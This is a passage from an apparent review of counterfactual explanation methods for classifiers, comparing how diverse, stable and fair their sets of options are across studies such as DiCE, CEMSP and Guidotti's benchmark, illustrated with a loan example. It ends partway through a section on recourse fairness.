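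DiCE's validity was close to 100 per cent on every dataset and for every set size. The simpler methods did well when generating one counterfactual, but their validity fell as the set size increased. On COMPAS, which has a single numerical attribute, neither could find more than six counterfactuals for any person. LendingClub was easier, and repeated random starts also reached about 100 per cent there.

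For numerical attributes, DiCE's options were further apart than those of the other methods on all four datasets, by up to eleven times on LendingClub with ten options. For categorical attributes, the simpler methods had a diversity close to zero on Adult and LendingClub, so their options nearly always had the same occupation, for example. These scores are average distances between options rather than the determinant that DiCE maximises, which makes the test less circular. But moving options further from the person also raises the average distance between them, and DiCE's options did lie further away. The loss of proximity on categorical attributes was at most about 30 per cent. The step that undoes small changes recovered some proximity on numerical attributes but made the options differ on fewer of them.

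On the linear models, DiCE also beat Russell's method on validity and diversity, and on Adult and LendingClub its options were closer to the person and changed fewer attributes. Part of the validity gap arises because the score counts every missing option as a failure, even though an applicant with four real routes to approval is no worse off without a tenth. Russell's method stops when it runs out of new options, and on COMPAS it never found more than four.

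The published examples look worse than the averages. For a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education who was predicted to earn $50,000 or less, one of the four counterfactuals was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. For a black woman whom the COMPAS model predicted would reoffend, one option changed only her race to white, which is useful to an auditor but not to her.

Mothilal and colleagues also checked their results on the Adult dataset against two rules: nobody can lose a degree, and nobody can gain one without getting older. Over a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke one of these rules. A valid, close and diverse set can therefore still include changes that a person could not make. The paper proposes filtering out such counterfactuals afterwards.

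### A simple model in place of a reader

Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the counterfactuals help someone understand the model by simulating the reader described earlier, who guesses each new decision from the most similar case already seen. The simulated reader knew only the original instance and up to ten counterfactuals. For each instance, the researchers drew 1,000 random cases within a fixed radius and compared the reader's guesses with the model's decisions. They used LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the instance, as a baseline.

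They scored the guesses with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if most predicted approvals are right and few real ones are missed. With four counterfactuals on Adult, at the smallest radius, the reader scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also did better in most other settings. One exception was LendingClub with ten counterfactuals at the same radius, where the reader missed many approvals and scored below LIME. But 61 per cent of the reader's predicted approvals were right. LIME predicted approval for most cases, and 19 per cent of those predictions were right.

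The comparison supports the usefulness of counterfactuals more than the usefulness of diversity. Simulated readers trained on the simpler methods' counterfactuals scored about as well as those trained on DiCE's, except on LendingClub. Scores also rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suspect that two may be enough on these datasets. The simulated reader never forgets a case or misjudges a distance. They describe it as a best case and consider a study of real people the proper test.

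### Collecting trade-offs

DiCE needs weights for its terms, and the right weights are hard to know in advance. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) avoids weights by minimising four quantities separately: the gap between the model's output and the desired one, the distance from the instance, the number of changed attributes, and the distance to the nearest real record. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. The method looks for the Pareto set, the counterfactuals that no other dominates.

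It finds them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, mixes and randomly alters their attributes, and selects the best for the next generation. Among candidates that rank equally by dominance, it prefers those that differ most from the rest, both in the four quantities and in their attributes. According to *CountARFactuals* (2024), the final output is the Pareto set over all generations.

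This produces diversity in criteria but can remove diversity in actions. Suppose both of Ana's routes at the original lender lead to equally typical cases. "Income 40" requires a change of 9 and "debt 10" a change of 10, and they tie on everything else. "Income 40" dominates "debt 10", so the final set leaves out the option that would have matched her letter to Ben's. "Income 55" can stay in if more approved customers earn about that much.

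Dandl and colleagues got a similar result with a real model of German credit data. They explained the prediction for a 22-year-old woman who had borrowed 5,951 DM over 48 months, and whose probability of being a good risk was 0.41. The method found 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached a probability of at least 0.5. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86 per cent also reduced the amount. The set covers one region in detail, but nearly all the counterfactuals in it involve borrowing less or repaying sooner.

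In a benchmark on ten datasets, Dandl and colleagues limited every method to ten counterfactuals per instance. Their method's options dominated all 349 of the DiCE options they compared. However, none of the four quantities used in the comparison measures diversity, which DiCE seeks even though it pushes options farther from the original instance. Their method dominated fewer of the options from Ustun and colleagues' method, which favours small changes: only 31 per cent on one dataset and 45 per cent on another.

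Counterfactuals with good trade-offs can also be unrealistic. For a diabetes patient with a blood glucose of 120, two of the method's six best counterfactuals lowered glucose to about 3 and reduced the number of pregnancies from 11 to 6.35.

Genetic search is now a standard alternative to a weighted sum of objectives. *ACTER* (2024) uses it to find diverse sequences of actions that would have kept a trained agent from failing, because a weighted sum gives one answer per run and must be rerun with different weights to find others.

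### One option from each region

The region-based methods in Laugel and colleagues' review, which find one counterfactual per region, depend heavily on where the borders run. Suppose the original lender divides incomes at 20, 40 and 60:

| Region | Nearest approved case for Ana |
|---|---|
| Income below 20 | Income just below 20, and debt 10 |
| Income from 20 to below 40 | Debt 10 |
| Income from 40 to 60 | Income 40 |
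| Income above 60 | Income just above 60 |

Two of the options are useful. The others would have her earn less while repaying debt, or earn far more than necessary. Regions based on age would be worse, because the lender ignores age, so the search would return "income 40" for each age group.

Ben's search uses the same four fixed regions as Ana's and returns the same four options, so their letters match. The other designs lack this advantage. Fixed regions don't guarantee matching letters for other models, since two applicants could still have different nearest counterfactuals within one region.

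### DiCE and Alibi

The software library that grew out of DiCE now also works with models that have no gradients. In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) tested three of its methods, and one from the Alibi library, on XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. DiCE-Random samples changes at random, DiCE-Genetic evolves a population of candidates, and DiCE-KDTree looks for similar people in the training data who received the other decision. The Alibi method uses reinforcement learning to train a generator of counterfactuals.

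Each method had to return five counterfactuals per person and succeeded if at least one was valid. On the Adult dataset, Alibi's method succeeded for 96.5 per cent of people and each DiCE method for 76 per cent. On the German credit data, all four methods succeeded for everyone. These figures don't show how many people received more than one valid counterfactual. Despite its title, the study reports no diversity score.

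Its examples are more informative. For a 41-year-old manual worker with capital gains (profits from selling assets) of $2,174, all five of Alibi's options raised the gains to between $9,349 and $9,539. Some also changed his occupation, education or country. Counting distinct sets of changed attributes gives this list a k_eff of 4, although every option depends on a similar increase in capital gains. All five also lowered his age by a year or two, violating the constraint that age could only increase. DiCE-Random proposed capital gains of up to $75,157 and, in one option, listed the man as a wife.

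Yuan and colleagues also conclude that DiCE-Random stays closest to real data, but this result looks unreliable. DiCE-KDTree returns existing records, so its distance to the nearest record should be zero. Its reported average distance is instead 8.000 on Adult and 13.000 on German credit data, exactly the number of categorical attributes in each dataset. The calculation probably counted every categorical value as a mismatch. The averages for Alibi and DiCE-Genetic are only slightly higher, so they may contain the same error.

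### The determinant in later methods

Like Asael and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues reward a high determinant. The loss of their method, GradCFA, combines this reward with terms for sparsity and closeness to real data. When a search ends with too high a loss, GradCFA adds random noise to the changed attributes and searches again from there.

On credit-approval data, GradCFA's sets had an average determinant of 0.96, against 0.84 for DiCE and 0.68 for CARE, a genetic method. GradCFA also changed fewer attributes than DiCE, but its counterfactuals were slightly further from the person's original attributes. The margin over DiCE is hard to interpret because Sanderson and colleagues tuned GradCFA's settings on the same test data they used for the comparison.

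They also removed terms from the loss. With only validity and distance, the determinant was 0.86 on the credit data and 0.82 on records of fetal health. Adding the diversity term raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.90, and raised the determinant on a dataset about obesity from 0.04 to 0.84. Without the term, random starting points had already produced varied options on the first two datasets but almost identical ones on the third, so a test on the first two alone would make the diversity term look nearly unnecessary. On the obesity data, adding the term also increased the average distance from the person from 0.06 to 0.17.

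DiCE is now often used as a baseline in studies that don't measure diversity. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DiCE always produced valid counterfactuals on three datasets. On Australian credit data, its average cost was 8.96, compared with 1.76 for Ustun and colleagues' method, which succeeded for 82 per cent of people. However, DiCE was explaining a neural network and the other method a linear model. The test also included the cost that diversity adds to DiCE's counterfactuals but didn't measure the diversity itself.

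### Diverse counterfactual images

Most methods for producing counterfactuals for image classifiers, which are altered pictures, vary them only by restarting with different random numbers. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* introduces a method called SCE that works much like Russell's. After changing one part of a picture, SCE locks that change, so the next counterfactual has to get the other decision some other way. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE darkened the hair in one counterfactual and altered masculine or feminine features in another, which exposed the classifier's dependence on gender.

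To test each component of SCE, the study used synthetic pictures of a square on a plain background. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of the square, but the two brightnesses were correlated in the training data, and it had learned to rely on the background. With all its components, SCE scored 95.5 for diversity, where 0 means that two counterfactuals change the picture in the same way and 100 means that the changes are unrelated. The score fell to 7.4 without the lock, and to 6.5 with the lock but without the component that limits each counterfactual to a few changes. The lock evidently needs that component, because a first counterfactual that alters everything slightly leaves few other changes for the next one to make.

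The study also measured how useful the counterfactuals were, using a program in place of a person. The program had information on which properties of a picture should matter, used the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and retrained the classifier. This removed 93.4 per cent of the classifier's errors with all of SCE's components and 89.9 per cent without the lock, even though removing the lock reduced diversity by more than nine tenths. This classifier had one main flaw, which a single counterfactual could reveal, so a model with several flaws might gain more from diversity.

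### Two similar applicants

The tests score each person's set separately and average the results over many people. The scores measure whether the options are valid, close to the person's original data and different from each other, so they would not change if two applicants with nearly identical files received lists with nothing in common. DiCE's random starting points make this a real possibility, even when the same weights are used for everyone.

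Russell looked at two similar applicants whom the FICO model had rated as bad risks, and printed their complete lists of options, nine for one and eight for the other. The first option in each list involved the same code for missed payments and a longer time since the last credit inquiry, though one applicant also had to change a third attribute. Both lists also had an option that changed only the average age of the applicant's credit accounts, to 298 months for one and 352 for the other.

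Russell found the lists very similar overall and saw this as a benefit for people who receive repeated explanations as their data slowly change. But the evidence is a single pair, compared by eye, and the method was designed for variety rather than stability. Its bans also depend on the counterfactuals it finds first, so it can apply different bans from the start for two applicants whose nearest counterfactuals differ.

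## Experiments that measure diversity and stability together

Testing diversity and stability together requires two sets of counterfactuals, one for an instance and one for a slightly changed version of it. Distances between counterfactuals within each set measure diversity, and distances between the two sets measure stability. Leofante and Potyka ran this test on DiCE and on a practical version of their exhaustive explainer.

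### From known cases to a short list

The practical method builds its list from cases in the training data, in four steps:

1. Find the known cases that get a different decision from the instance, and sort them by their distance from it.
2. Keep the near ones, either a fixed number or all those within some percentage of the smallest distance.
3. Start a list with the nearest case. Go through the others in order, and add a case only if it differs enough from every case already on the list.
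4. From each case on the list, move back along the straight line towards the instance until just before the decision changes.

In step 3, "differs enough" can refer to the distance between two options or to the angle between them as seen from the instance. The main experiments required a cosine distance of at least 0.5, meaning an angle of at least 60 degrees.

Step 4 tests the point halfway between the instance and the known case. If that point still gets the instance's decision, the border lies beyond it, and the search continues in the far half of the line. Otherwise it continues in the near half. Each test halves the remaining stretch, so a case at a distance of 3 needs five tests to locate the border to within 0.1. The search returns the end of the stretch that has the new decision, so the counterfactual is always valid.

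Suppose the lender has approved five customers in the past.

| Approved customer | Income | Debt | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 42 | 21 | 12 | 14 |
| Q | 30 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| R | 45 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| S | 28 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| T | 60 | 5 | 44 | 44 |

If step 2 keeps the nearest four, T drops out for both applicants. Ana's list starts with P. Q is added because it lies in a very different direction, but R and S are left out because R lies in almost the same direction as P, and S in almost the same direction as Q. Ben's list starts with Q, then P is added, and R and S are again left out. Ana and Ben end up with the same pair in a different order.

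The search along the line then gives Ana "income 40 with debt 20.8" and "debt 10 with income 30.2". Ben gets "income 40 with debt 20.7" and "debt 10". These lists are about 0.2 apart by either set distance, although Ana and Ben are 2 apart. The lists are so similar because both searches moved toward the same two customers.

Ana's first option is slightly odd, since it has her borrow another 0.8 thousand while raising her income. This happens because P owes a little more than she does and the search can only follow the line to P. DiCE has a final step that undoes small unnecessary changes like this. Leofante and Potyka's method has no such step, and they did not measure sparsity.

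### Results against DiCE

Leofante and Potyka used five datasets with 7 to 58 numerical attributes, all rescaled to the range 0 to 1. The tasks were to predict diabetes, high levels of nitrogen dioxide (the "no2" dataset), credit risk, spam email and the popularity of news articles. They trained a small neural network for each dataset, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Accuracy ranged from 60 per cent on no2 to 93 per cent on credit risk.

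For each test instance, they generated up to five options. They then drew a new instance with the same decision from a normal distribution centred on the original, and generated options for that one too. They did this three times per instance and averaged the results. The table gives the figures for three datasets, with distance measured as the plain sum of changes.

| Dataset | Method | Mean set distance | Distance between options | Distance from the instance |
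|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Leofante and Potyka | 0.21 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Diabetes | DiCE | 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| News | Leofante and Potyka | 0.88 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| News | DiCE | 1.73 | 1.91 | 3.59 |
| Spam | Leofante and Potyka | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Spam | DiCE | 4.20 | 8.02 | 7.26 |

On the diabetes and news data, the new method was more stable than DiCE, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original instance and at least as diverse. It was also much faster, taking 0.30 seconds per instance on the news data compared with 339 seconds for DiCE.

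The spam result is harder to interpret. The new method's lists changed far less than DiCE's, but its options were also far closer together, which left less room for change. Dividing the mean set distance by the distance between options adjusts for this. The ratio is 0.15 for the new method and 0.25 for DiCE on the diabetes data, and 0.26 and 0.91 on the news data. On the spam data it is 0.82 for the new method and 0.52 for DiCE, so DiCE was more stable relative to the spread of its options.

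The results also varied widely around these averages. The new method's mean set distance was 0.21 on the diabetes data, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.88 on the news data, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Because a set distance can't be negative, deviations this large suggest that many lists hardly changed while a few changed a great deal, which could happen if a small move sometimes swaps one option for another. If the deviations describe 20 separate instances, the new method's diabetes average is uncertain by about 0.04 and DiCE's by about 0.02, so the gap of 0.12 between them is probably real. The gap between the maximum set distances on the same data, 0.51 and 0.66, could be chance, since their standard deviations are 0.44 and 0.25.

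Leofante and Potyka report 20 instances in their text but 50 in the headings of their results tables, so the number is unclear. One of their figures for DiCE must also be wrong. On the no2 data they give it a mean set distance of 0.87 and a maximum set distance of 0.47, but they prove in the same paper that the mean can never exceed the maximum. The 0.87 was probably copied from the wrong row, because it and its standard deviation are identical to those for DiCE's distance between options on that dataset. In their tuning runs, DiCE's mean set distance on no2 was 0.27.

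They don't state the size of the noise, so a reader can't tell how similar the "similar" instances were. They tuned their own method on 50 extra pairs of instances but ran DiCE with its default settings. Running DiCE twice on the same instance, without noise, would have shown how much of its instability comes from its random starting points and how much from the change in the instance.

### Leaving out the final search

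Leofante and Potyka suspected that the final search makes the options more alike, so they reran the method without it, returning the known cases on its list.

| Dataset | Final search | Distance between options | Mean set distance | Maximum set distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | With | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes | Without | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| no2 | With | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| no2 | Without | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
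| News | With | 3.45 | 0.88 | 1.94 |
| News | Without | 4.35 | 0.79 | 2.14 |

Diversity and the maximum set distance both rose on all three datasets. Since nothing else about the method changed, this is direct evidence of a tension between diversity and stability. Leofante and Potyka report a slight increase in both measures of instability, but the mean set distance hardly changed on the diabetes data and fell on the other two datasets.

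The example of Ana and Ben suggests why the two measures might diverge. Without the final search, they would both see the records of customers P and Q, and their lists would be identical. The known cases don't change from person to person, so the mean stays low when two similar people are matched with the same ones. But if one person's list includes a case that the other's leaves out, the maximum rises, because the cases lie further from both people and from each other, making the gap larger than before.

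Part of the tension between diversity and stability may come from scale. On the diabetes data, the distance between options, the maximum set distance and the distance from the instance all grew by 22 to 24 per cent. Moving every option away from the instance by the same proportion would produce these increases without making the advice more varied or more erratic.

The tuning runs also compared the two ways of filtering in step 3. With the plain sum of changes as the distance, filtering by distance instead of angle gave less diverse but more stable lists on four of the five datasets. On the diabetes data, the distance between options fell from 1.39 to 0.93 and the mean set distance from 0.25 to 0.12. On the fifth dataset, Spam, filtering by distance improved both diversity and stability. Leofante and Potyka preferred the angle filter for its overall results, which in most cases meant accepting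 somewhat less stable lists in return for more diverse ones.

### A benchmark of many explainers

Guidotti's survey benchmarks more than a dozen explainers, which differ much more in design than these variants. It uses one dataset on census incomes, one on reoffending, and two on credit. He trained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) and a neural network on each dataset, and explained 100 instances per model.

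To measure stability, he compared the options for each instance with those for its nearest neighbour in the data that had received the same decision. The neighbour is a real case, so he did not have to choose a noise level. He also ran each explainer twice on the same instance.

Among the explainers from existing software libraries, DiCE and CBCE produced the most diverse sets. CBCE looks for a known pair of similar cases with different decisions and copies the differences between them onto the applicant. Of these explainers, CBCE was the least stable across neighbouring instances, and DiCE was the least stable when run twice on the same instance. CEML, which returns only one counterfactual, was the most stable across neighbouring instances.

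That looks like a clear conflict between diversity and stability, but the way Guidotti measures instability contributes to it:

instability = 1 / (1 + d(x, x̄)) · (average distance between every option for x and every option for x̄)

Here x̄ is the neighbour. The set distances of Leofante and Potyka match each option with its closest counterpart in the other set. Guidotti's formula compares each option with every option in the other set, so two identical letters with varied options still count as far apart. With distances in thousands, Ana's and Ben's letters would score as follows.

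| Ana's letter | Ben's letter | Guidotti's instability | Mean set distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40 | Debt 10 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Income 40, or debt 10 | Income 40, or debt 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Income 40, or income 41 | Income 40, or income 41 | 0.5 | 1 |

Offering both routes still scores better than the single options, but the repetitive letters score best by far. If an explainer gave Ana the same two routes on two runs, its instability would be 9.5, which equals the diversity of the set by Guidotti's own measure, so a diverse explainer can't be perfectly stable under this formula.

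His results don't entirely fit the formula. Of the several simple explainers he wrote himself, the two most diverse were one that picked the nearest cases from a small sample of the data and one that took cases from the leaves of a decision tree. By the formula, both should have scored badly when run twice on the same instance, yet he describes them as consistently stable. The two he found unstable were the ones that use random procedures. His software may therefore compute the score differently from the published formula, and because he presents the scores only as graphs, it is hard to say how much of the conflict comes from the measure itself.

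Stability scores for some single-counterfactual explainers are also unreliable. Three of them often failed to find a counterfactual for one or both of the two neighbours, which left no pair to compare. Guidotti attributes the high stability of one of the three, an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method, to its starting the search at the instance itself instead of at a random point.

A single list of counterfactuals can look good even when the method that produced it is unstable. For an applicant refused a loan in the German credit data, a method that samples in a growing sphere around the instance gave three options: adding a co-applicant, adding a co-applicant while being unemployed, and having no telephone. Judging by eye, Guidotti thought this was perhaps the best set, because the options differed from one another, made only small changes and avoided attributes such as age. But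 in the benchmark, the method was one of the two least stable on repeated runs, and he warns that a second run might give the applicant quite different advice.

No explainer did well on every property. Those that pick real cases, or build counterfactuals from the values in real cases, had the best balance between closeness, diversity and realism, and Guidotti suggests trying them first. Leofante and Potyka's method, which he did not test, also starts from real cases. But CBCE belongs to this group too, so starting from real cases does not guarantee stability.

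### Pooling several explainers

If each explainer has only some of the desired properties, combining them might provide the rest. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, do this in the way that a random forest combines decision trees. They run several simple explainers, each on a random sample of the known cases and a random selection of the attributes that a person can change. Then they pool all the counterfactuals and choose a set S of at most k that maximises

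(number of pooled counterfactuals that are among the h most similar to some member of S) − λ · (total distance of S from the instance)

The first term rewards diversity, because two similar options have mostly the same neighbours and so together cover few of the pool's counterfactuals. Suppose Ana's pool contains incomes of 40, 41 and 42 and debts of 10, 9 and 8, and each option covers its h = 3 nearest neighbours, counting itself. "Income 40, or income 41" covers only the three income options, while "income 40, or debt 10" covers all six. Both pairs have a total distance of 19 from Ana, so the second scores better whatever the value of λ.

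Guidotti and Ruggieri expect the ensemble to be stable by analogy with classifiers, where combining many models makes predictions vary less. The analogy is imperfect because a random forest takes a vote or an average, so the errors of individual trees partly cancel, while the ensemble of explainers picks a few counterfactuals from its pool and can still pick an unusual one that landed there by chance. Two runs for Ana with different random samples could therefore produce different pools and different letters. A large enough pool would reduce the problem, since it would contain something close to every good option each time.

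### Fixed target values

Wang and colleagues aimed for both stability and diversity by fixing in advance the values that a counterfactual may use. Their method, CEMSP, relies on normal ranges, such as a resting heart rate of 60 to 100 or a body mass index of 18.5 to 24.9. It assumes that an unfavourable prediction comes from values outside these ranges. Any attribute it changes moves to the nearest end of its range, so patients with body mass indexes of 39 and 40 both get a target of 24.9.

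It then looks for every minimal combination of such changes, meaning one that alters the decision and contains no smaller combination that also does. If the lender regards incomes of at least 40 and debts of at most 10 as normal, Ana and Ben both get "income 40" and "debt 10". Making both changes is not minimal, because either one alone alters the decision.

Since the method returns all minimal combinations, it also avoids the problem of Cara and Dan, whose two-option letters differed because their second-best routes were different. If savings had a third range, both would get all three routes. But the list can be long, with up to 252 minimal combinations for ten abnormal attributes when any five changes are enough.

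To avoid testing every combination, the method assumes that moving one more attribute into its normal range never makes the favourable decision less likely. So if a combination fails, every combination within it also fails, and if it succeeds, every combination that contains it also succeeds. Each test of the model can rule out many others, and a standard solver for logical formulas keeps track of the combinations that remain. The solver can also enforce further conditions, such as leaving one attribute unchanged.

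Minimality also guarantees some diversity. Neither of two different minimal combinations can contain the other, so each changes an attribute that the other doesn't, and the two counterfactuals differ on at least two attributes. Count-diversity is therefore at least 2/d, where d is the number of attributes. Ana's lender uses two attributes, so this lower bound is 1, the highest possible value. With ten attributes it is only 0.2.

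An example from a hepatitis C dataset shows a limit of the guarantee. For a patient with six abnormal blood values, the method found four counterfactuals, all of which lowered the liver enzyme AST from 75 to 35. Three also changed one other value (bilirubin, cholinesterase or protein), and the fourth also changed two other enzymes. The four combinations are distinct, but a patient who could not lower AST could use none of them.

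Wang and colleagues compared CEMSP with five other methods, including DiCE, on the hepatitis data, on thyroid data and on artificial data with four attributes. They added normally distributed noise to each instance and compared the sets of counterfactuals from before and after, using a set distance that takes the larger of the distances in the two directions instead of averaging them. When Ana's letter gives both routes and Ben's gives only the debt route, this distance is 10.5, whereas Leofante and Potyka's mean set distance is 5.75. CEMSP's sets changed the least. The three methods whose sets changed the most, including DiCE, all have random elements.

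Its distance-based diversity was competitive, but its count-diversity was lower than that of methods that change many attributes at once. It returned only one counterfactual on the thyroid data, so those results provide evidence of stability but none about sets of counterfactuals.

Some of the advantage comes from the information that CEMSP receives. In the artificial data, an instance belongs to the favourable class if, for example, its first attribute exceeds 0.5, and Wang and colleagues set the normal range for that attribute to begin at 0.55, which in effect gave the method the location of the class boundary. One competitor, CFProto, also received the ends of the ranges as a target and was more stable than the same kind of search without them. The smallest noise had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, and at that level the test of a randomized method mostly measures how much its results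 vary from run to run.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the model from a different random start and measured how far the counterfactuals moved. CEMSP did best here too. This measure doesn't show whether the old counterfactuals stayed valid. A method called SNS, for example, looks for counterfactuals that keep their decision after retraining, but it did poorly at producing the same values again. An applicant could rely on such a method's advice after a model change and still get entirely different advice on reapplying.

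### Other properties under the name of robustness

Two more recent studies also report on "robustness", but neither measures the stability of a diverse set. Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz (2025), in *DiCE-Extended*, add a fourth term to DiCE's loss, which rewards counterfactuals that are similar to slightly altered copies of themselves:

robustness = 2 · |c ∩ c′| / (|c| + |c′|), where c′ is c with noise added

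This is the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, a standard measure of overlap that is unrelated to DiCE despite the similar name. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no elements in common. Because it compares sets, Bakir and colleagues first convert each counterfactual into a string of zeros and ones.

For Ana, this would mean comparing "income 40" with "income 40.1", without involving Ben. The comparison is closer to robustness to noisy execution, but it doesn't measure that either, because the coefficient doesn't depend on the model's decision. An income of 39.9 is very close to 40, but the lender would still refuse it.

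The term also seems to have little influence on the search. When Bakir and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 1, the robustness value changed by only about 0.0003. This could be because the counterfactuals are converted to zeros and ones, which small noise rarely flips.

Bakir and colleagues tested their extended version of DiCE on the four datasets that Mothilal and colleagues had used, with three kinds of model software. Validity was higher than with ordinary DiCE in 10 of the 12 combinations and lower in the other two, both on German credit data. The largest gains were on the COMPAS data, where validity rose from 0.49 to 0.90 in one case. Ordinary DiCE did much worse in these tests than in Mothilal and colleagues' tests, where its validity was close to 100 per cent. Bakir and colleagues report neither a diversity score nor a comparison between similar instances, so their results don't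 establish whether the extended method balances diversity and stability.

Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, measure stability, but for one counterfactual at a time. They tested three explainers that use generative models (networks trained to produce realistic data) to alter images of handwritten digits so that a classifier would label them as 8s. They then added slight noise to the original image and measured how far the new counterfactual was from the old one, both pixel by pixel and with an index of visual similarity.

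The explainer REVISE, which searches a compressed representation of the image, always found a valid counterfactual, but tiny changes to the original image could make the counterfactual look quite different. Sahatova and colleagues suggest that the search may take a different path from the altered image and end at a different valid counterfactual. In their results, REVISE's counterfactuals vary more than those of the other two methods, but they conclude that the other two deviate more.

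They also retrained the classifier ten times and counted the counterfactuals that became invalid. With a classifier that distinguished only between 1 and 8, 19.5 per cent of REVISE's counterfactuals became invalid and 1.5 per cent of CounteRGAN's. But only 15 per cent of CounteRGAN's counterfactuals were valid before retraining, so few could become invalid. 80.5 per cent of REVISE's counterfactuals remained valid under the new classifiers, compared with 13.5 per cent of CounteRGAN's.

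### A second option as insurance

A diverse set is also useful because the model may change. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the lender will raise its income threshold before Ana reapplies, and a 30 per cent chance that it will lower its debt limit. If her letter gives only "income 40", that advice has a 70 per cent chance of staying correct. If it gives both the income and debt routes, and the two changes are independent, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one route will still be correct.

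Similar options don't offer this protection. A rise in the threshold to 45 invalidates both "income 40" and "income 41". The protection also disappears if the lender tends to tighten both conditions together, as it might in a recession.

Ana benefits from a second route only if she can still switch to it. If she has spent a year raising her income to 40 and finds that the threshold is now 45, she can take the debt route, but she has to start from a debt of 20. A single option with a margin, such as "income 45", would have protected her against the same change. However, she would have had to earn the extra five thousand even if the lender changed nothing, whereas she only has to act on a second route if she needs it.

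Measuring the value of this insurance would require retraining the model and counting how often at least one option in each set remained valid. In the experiments here, Wang and colleagues instead recorded how far the sets moved after retraining, and Sahatova and colleagues checked validity for only one counterfactual per image. A set can work well as insurance even if it scores badly on stability. For example, Ana's two routes may both remain valid under the lender's new model while Ben's letter, from the same model, lists two others.

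## Fairness tests of whether similar people get similar explanations

Ana and Ben might object that their different letters are unfair. Researchers who study this objection usually start from a principle about decisions.

### From similar decisions to similar explanations

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, hold that a fair classifier treats similar people similarly. Their classifier M can involve chance, so it gives each person a probability of each outcome. For any two people x and y, they require

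D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how different their probabilities are. If Ana and Ben are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Replacing M(x) with the set of counterfactuals for x gives a condition on explanations, much like the stability condition of Leofante and Potyka. But randomizing helps less with explanations. Suppose an explainer gave Ana "income 40" with a probability of 55 per cent and "debt 10" otherwise, and gave Ben "income 40" with a probability of 45 per cent and "debt 10" otherwise. Their probabilities would differ by only 10 points, but they would get different letters about half the time.

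Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a narrower principle that among people with the same relevant attributes, explanations should not depend on a protected attribute such as race or gender. Ana's and Ben's letters satisfy this principle because the lender looks only at income and debt, and Ana and Ben differ in these. But the letters violate the broader principle, which also covers people whose relevant attributes are only similar.

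Advice can differ in the attributes it names or in the size of the change it requires. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes two people with comparable finances whom a model refuses a loan. One learns that a salary 10,000 higher would help, and the other that a co-signer and a better credit score would. The paper treats this difference as a sign of bias, but the example of Ana and Ben shows that it can also happen when two possible changes are almost the same size. Their letters name different attributes but require changes of the same size, 9. If two applicants had to earn 9 and 14 thousand more, their letters would name the same attribute but require changes of different sizes.

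### Matching applicants across groups

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) tests whether explanations of a model's credit decisions agree for comparable people from different groups. Popoola and Sheppard matched each person with a real person from the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They call this match a "counterfactual", although the matched person doesn't have to receive a different decision.

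For both people in a matched pair, Popoola and Sheppard calculated how much each attribute moved the model's score away from a common reference point. They then scaled the two lists of contributions to the same length and took half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the attributes contribute in the same proportions and 1 if the contributions are exactly opposite. They counted matched people with the same decision but different contributions as cases of "hidden bias". They also trained a model to keep matched people's contributions similar.

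| Dataset and groups | Difference in reasons, ordinary model | Difference in reasons, their model | Hidden bias, ordinary model | Hidden bias, their model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, by gender | 0.559 | 0.208 | 67.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult, by gender | 0.478 | 0.083 | 67.8% | 1.0% |
| US mortgages, by race | 0.360 | 0.159 | 50.7% | 1.0% |
| Artificial data | 0.293 | 0.275 | 38.9% | 30.0% |

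Three standard methods for making decisions fairer raised the share of hidden bias to about 90 per cent on the German and Adult datasets, so people who receive equal decisions may still receive them for different reasons.

But the score can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose a model uses only income and gives it the same weight for everyone, and the reference income is 50 thousand. Income contributes +1 for a person earning 51 thousand and −1 for a match earning 49 thousand. These explanations are exact opposites when scaled to the same length, so the pair gets the worst possible score of 1.

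The artificial data support the same conclusion. The true outcomes depended only on financial attributes unrelated to group, and the ordinary model predicted them almost perfectly. Yet 39 per cent of people counted as cases of hidden bias. Matching people within the same group would have shown how much of the difference had nothing to do with group, but Popoola and Sheppard report no such comparison. They also compared reasons rather than advice, so the study can't show whether matched applicants would have received the same options.

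### Fair predictions and the cost of recourse

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness*, did compare advice. They generated 3,357 counterfactuals, using five datasets, three types of model and three explainers. For each measure of effort, they calculated

burden = max(0, average for the disadvantaged group − average for the advantaged group)

The measures were the distance to the counterfactual, the number of attributes changed, and how far the model's score passed the approval threshold.

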